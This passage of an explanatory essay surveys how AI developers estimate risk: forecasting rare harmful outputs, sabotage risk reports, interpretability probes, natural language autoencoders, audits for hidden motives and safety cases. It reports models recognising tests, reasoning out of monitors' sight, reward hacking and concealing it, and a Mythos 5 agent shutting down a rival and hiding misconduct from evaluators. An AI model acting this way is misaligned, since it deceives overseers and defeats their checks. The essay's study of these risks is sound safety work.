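Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures by measuring how close each test request came to producing one. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of a harmful answer to a given request its elicitation probability. For some kinds of answer they can calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities, without waiting for the harmful answer to appear. If each of n requests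 after release has its own probability p_i, then

chance of at least one harmful answer = 1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n)

Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger number of requests will include worse ones. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of requests.

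Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst request in a typical hundred has a 0.1 per cent (10^-3) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in a typical thousand has a 1 per cent (10^-2) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. The straight line means it shrinks by a third of its current size with each further tenfold increase in requests.

| Number of requests | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst request |
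|---|---|---|
| 100 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | −2 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | −0.89 | 13% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader test, the method's forecasts for the single worst request were too low 34 per cent of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of only the highest ten, were too low 72 per cent of the time.

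A factor of ten is a wide margin, but 900 test requests without a failure would by themselves give only an upper bound of 1 in 300 on the average failure rate. The forecasts use near misses, which a count of failures ignores. Similarly, NASA could have learned more from the damaged O-rings on earlier shuttle flights than from the absence of a disaster.

The method depends on requests after release resembling those in the test, which Jones and colleagues explicitly assume. But real attackers change their approach when one fails, and ordinary users think of things that testers didn't. It also depends on the line staying straight beyond the data, the same kind of assumption that made the shuttle's risk at 31°F so uncertain. With only ten scores, a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast.

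Test recognition would break the first assumption, and testing more requests would not fix the problem. If a model behaves badly only when it concludes that nobody is checking, extending the line from its test results predicts only how it would behave under observation at a larger scale. A model that misbehaves only on some rare signal is just as hard to forecast, because the test contains no near misses. The method suits failures that become gradually more likely from one request to the next.

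### Safe because it is weak

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe on their own initiative. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible. The assessment covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that it also applied to future models within a stated scope.

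By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low". The Japanese news site ITmedia reported that the new assessment covered Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model Anthropic used internally. In one experiment, several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival. It also hid some of its misconduct from the evaluation.

METR reviewed the misalignment section of that report in October 2026. Its best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring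 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model's limited abilities are a good reason to consider it safe for now. They are also easier to check than its intentions, since testers can give it a hard task and see whether it fails, provided it isn't underperforming on purpose. But the reason expires when developers build a more capable model, which they are trying to do. A simple formula shows how quickly this can happen:

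risk = chance that the model attempts serious harm × chance that it succeeds if it tries

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of attempting serious harm and a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if it tries. The risk is 1 in 20,000. If its successor is just as likely to try but has a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding, the risk is 1 in 200, a hundred times higher. The older model's record would give no sign of the increase, because the chance of an attempt hasn't changed. Evidence that training had made an attempt less likely might carry over to a successor trained in the same way, but evidence that an attempt would probably fail cannot, because the successor is built to be more capable.

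Better safeguards could keep the second number low, but they would have to improve as fast as the models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, summarises a METR study which found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, the six months between Anthropic's February and August reports would bring as much progress as a year at the earlier rate.

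Outside reviews can lag behind new models. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that another part of the February report had not adequately supported Anthropic's claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. The report and the review covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but Anthropic had given selected companies the more capable Mythos a month before the review.

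## Can looking inside AI models stand in for a long record?

Testing alone cannot show that an airliner's computers are reliable enough, so engineers also need to understand almost completely how the system works, what could go wrong and how the design prevents it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that developers of machine-learning systems cannot get this understanding, because they train the systems on examples and cannot follow the inner workings in detail. These developers can rely only on testing, even when a failure would be so serious that it must be very rare.

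They propose relying on the AI as little as possible. Simpler components, which they call guards, check the AI as it runs and step in when necessary. Suppose a system may fail dangerously no more than once in a million uses, and a guard misses one dangerous error in 10,000. The AI then has to avoid dangerous errors in only 99 uses out of 100, which about 300 failure-free tests can show, compared with 3 million without the guard. The calculation holds only if the guard catches this particular AI's errors at the same rate.

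A guard also needs a definition of what is unsafe. For a self-driving car, this could be getting closer than a minimum distance to other vehicles, but the guard may need AI to see them. Bloomfield and Rushby would put a simpler guard behind that one, and keep adding simpler guards until the last is conventional software that engineers can verify. A general assistant is harder to guard, because nobody can list everything it should not do. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many systems will also need some direct trust in the AI. How much trust is reasonable depends partly on what researchers can learn by looking inside it.

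### What researchers can see

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour by studying its internal computations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, researchers first hoped to find a separate neuron, or simple computing unit, for each concept, such as cats. They soon learned that models don't work that way, and in 2023 they found that combinations of neurons represent concepts. They used smaller AIs to map these combinations, but the results were disappointing. A combination labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. Different teams got different maps of the same model, and the maps generally worked no better than simpler tools for tasks such as detecting lies.

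Google DeepMind's interpretability team then moved from trying to reverse-engineer models to working on specific safety problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, 2025). Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to achieve, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey said they are not yet reliable enough to be a main defence.

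The need for these monitors is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some researchers still hope for a complete account. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, called this an important finding but warned against comparing it directly with an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent, and did not think it meant that interpretability would soon be solved. A safety argument would also need more than a list of what each neuron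 does. The heartbeat drugs did their known job and still killed patients, and a harmful behaviour could come from many neurons that each look harmless.

The simplest practical tool is a probe. To build one, researchers record a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce, while it processes many texts about cats, and average them to find a typical pattern. If the pattern appears again, the model is probably processing something about cats. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating on tasks and probes that detect this signal while the model works. But researchers have to suspect a problem before they can build a probe for it.

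### Putting activations into words

A newer method doesn't require researchers to start with a suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses two extra copies of the language model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation from the original model and describes it in ordinary language. The other, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must contain much of the same information.

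The researchers first trained both copies on summaries of the texts that had produced the activations. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for descriptions that led to accurate reconstructions, and trained the reconstructor at the same time. They measured progress with

share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

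This share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries. It rose to 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, so the descriptions still left out a good deal.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so the researchers checked whether the two copies had developed a private code. Translating the descriptions into French or reordering their points made the reconstructions only slightly worse, which suggests that the ordinary meaning of the words mattered. The researchers also tried editing a description. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description of its activation mentioned a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the description to refer to a mouse, rebuilt the activation from it and adjusted the model's activation to match the change. In about half of their attempts the model changed its rhyme, usually to "mouse" or "house".

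Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the method to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised a test without mentioning it. They took transcripts from 16 tests and from real use, and generated descriptions at 50 random points in each of the model's responses. An automated grader flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. On a sample of 186 descriptions, the grader agreed with two of the researchers 97 per cent of the time. The table combines their results with those in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

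| Source of the transcripts | Share with signs that the model recognised a test |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 26% |
| A test of whether the model takes destructive actions while programming | 16% |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Code | 4% |
| Ordinary conversations on Claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the test of destructive actions, the model never wrote that it suspected it was being tested. The 4 per cent for Claude Code was two transcripts out of 50, and in both the staff were designing tests. When the researchers rewrote test questions to sound more realistic, they found signs that the model recognised a test as often as before or less often.

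A thousand clean tests are weaker evidence of safety if a badly behaved model would recognise many of them as tests. Developers can use the method to find the tests that are easiest to recognise and rewrite them, but they cannot yet use it to work out how many of the thousand a model would recognise. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the method found fewer signs of recognition than the model had openly written, because the 50 points covered only a small part of a long response.

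Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

### What a clean audit is worth

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help auditors find a hidden motive. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that graded it, and to conceal this. The model put chocolate in every recipe, for example, because it had learned that graders like chocolate. The auditor, an AI agent, had to discover the motive behind dozens of such habits without seeing the model's training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 per cent without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

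This is a large improvement, but the auditor still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an audit would find it 15 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After an audit that finds nothing, the chance of a hidden motive is still 8.6 per cent. Fifteen such audits would bring it below 1 per cent if they were independent, but repeated audits with one tool would probably miss the same things. The results also depend on where researchers look. When they took activations from a later stage of the model's computation, the descriptions mentioned some of the model's habits but not the motive.

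A positive finding can be much more informative, provided that researchers confirm it by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed the model treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. Confirmation matters because the descriptions often contain false details. One mentioned a king whose name did not appear in the text, which was about his dynasty. That error is easy to catch by reading the text, but false statements about a model's reasoning are harder to check.

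The method also takes a lot of computation. The verbaliser writes hundreds of words or word fragments for every activation, so Anthropic considers it impractical to run on every part of a long transcript or to use for large-scale monitoring during training.

Looking inside a model may be most useful where its record doesn't apply. A language model's confidence in its answers is usually a good guide to their accuracy only on questions like those it was trained on. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) looks for internal values that help produce the answer, swapping a value from one question into another and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. These values helped predict whether the model would be right on unfamiliar kinds of question. The method needs a task with a known solution procedure, so it is easier to apply to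 arithmetic than to giving advice.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Forecasts based on near misses, like those for dangerous chemical information, still start from test requests that came fairly close to producing a harmful answer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies AI safety, looked for ways to estimate the chance of an output that random testing would probably never produce.

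The researchers used three very small language models, with one, two and four layers. In place of a harmful output, they chose particular word fragments and asked how often the model would pick each one as the next piece of text. The inputs were random strings of a defined type, such as Spanish word fragments, or "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type through each model to learn the true frequencies, and kept fragments that appeared between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. By the 3/n rule, that many runs without the output show only that its frequency is probably below 1 in 22,000.

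One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the output. It draws inputs from an altered mixture in which promising ones are more common, then corrects for the alteration:

estimated frequency = average of (chance of the input in the original mixture ÷ its chance in the altered one), counting only inputs that produce the output

If the altered mixture makes an input 1,000 times as common, each success with that input counts as one thousandth of a success. Wu and Hilton tried two versions. One adjusts each position in the string separately, and the other changes one fragment at a time, so it can find fragments that matter only in combination.

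The other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find such an input. Its main version records the activation from each of the 65,536 runs and splits it into two parts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the output appears only when both parts are unusually large, and that each part is large in about 1 run in 10,000. Each would be large about seven times in the sample, but probably never in the same run. The method pairs every first part with every second part, making 4.3 billion artificial activations, and about 1 in 100 million of these would produce the output.

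This calculation assumes that the two parts vary independently. The same assumption would have been wrong for the two Rolls-Royce engines that lost power near Heathrow.

Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling works only if it can find an input that triggers the output. If a model misbehaves only in response to a rare signal, the search may miss that signal and estimate the probability of misbehavior as zero.

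In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often estimated a probability of zero for the rarest outputs, while Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method tended to overestimate their probability. They proposed reaching the rare output in stages. For instance, a 1 in 100 million event can be split into eight successive steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. At each stage, their method discards the activations furthest from producing the output, copies the rest, and varies the copies while keeping them similar to activations the model normally produces. It then multiplies the chances at all the stages to estimate the output's probability.

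Their method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about equal on the two-layer model, when they treated overestimates and underestimates as equally bad. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A safety assessor would usually prefer an overestimate to an underestimate.

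The Alignment Research Center has also taken the idea further in simpler networks. Its paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) shows how to estimate a network's average output from its structure, using less computation than running it on random inputs. The networks were untrained, with random settings, so they lacked the patterns that training creates. Some of the centre's researchers conjecture that a calculation from structure can always match or beat sampling.

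These methods would come closest to replacing a long record, since they are meant to produce a failure rate without waiting for failures. But they need exact definitions of the output and the range of inputs. An output such as a word fragment is easy to define, but nobody has an exact definition of sabotage, or of everything that users and attackers might type.

### Proving safety in a model of the world

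In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI's behaviour meets the specification. For a chemical plant, the world model might be equations for pressure and temperature, and the specification might be a maximum pressure. The verifier could then check each valve setting the AI proposed, without anyone having to understand how the AI chose it.

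The guarantee covers only what the world model includes, as with any proof about a physical system. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps and find that the proposal covers three.

| Step | Part of the proposal |
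|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system's surroundings | World model |
| 2. State what the system should do | None |
| 3. Identify what could cause harm | None |
| 4. Set safety requirements | Safety specification |
| 5. Check that the requirements deal with every hazard | None |
| 6. Specify how the system will work | None |
| 7. Verify that the system meets its requirements | Verifier |
| 8. Assemble the whole safety case | None |

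According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure at step 7, and investigators have attributed them all to step 5. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor. The requirements did not deal properly with that fault, so proving that the software met them would not have prevented the crashes.

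Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the missing steps may be implicit in the proposal, and they prefer it to company safety plans that mostly test a model and then adjust it, which they compare to the fox guarding the henhouse. The aviation record is also an imperfect guide here. Step 7 seldom fails in aviation because engineers know how to verify ordinary software. They don't know how to verify AI, so a good verifier would make a bigger difference there. It would be most useful for a system whose surroundings are well understood, such as the chemical plant. Even step 1 is difficult for a general assistant, because it could be used almost anywhere.

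### How a safety case divides the work

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as that a model cannot carry out a certain kind of attack. Evidence is a fact or result that people can check, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The paper lists seven families of evidence, including test results, mechanisms, formal methods, expert judgement and data from use.

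A safety case can use each family of evidence for a different purpose, as in the guarded system that may fail no more than once in a million uses. Testing can support the claim that the AI makes dangerous errors in fewer than 1 use in 100. If the guard is simple enough, formal verification can support a claim about it. The safety case also needs an account of how both parts fail, to show that the guard would catch this AI's errors as well as it catches others. Data from use can then reveal errors in any of these claims.

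The task is harder when the claims concern the model's own intentions. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims that depend on different evidence.

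| Claim | Main evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records | Training rewarded it without anyone noticing |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | Test results | The model recognised the tests |
| Models have not attempted it in internal use | Operating record | Nobody noticed an attempt |
| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it | Trials of the monitors, and model internals | The model reasons in a way that monitors miss |

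The last claim determines how strong the operating record is as evidence. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would attempt subversion in internal use, and monitors would catch half of such models, a clean record lowers the chance only to about 5 per cent. If monitors would catch 99 per cent, a clean record lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. Goodfire, another of the assessors, will study the models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training.

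Outsiders will be able to check only part of this work. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the agreements but noted that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

Interpretability tools also need their own records. Researchers know the auditor's success rate of 12 to 15 per cent only because they planted a motive and counted how often the auditor found it. That figure comes from one model and one planted motive. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it describes, so a new model normally needs a new verbaliser, and researchers have to measure the new verbaliser's error rate.

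Lee and colleagues point out that conventional safety cases rely on a design that stays fixed after approval. An organisation that builds its service on another company's model often cannot control updates, and the supplier may change the model without notice. The safety case would then describe a system the organisation no longer uses.
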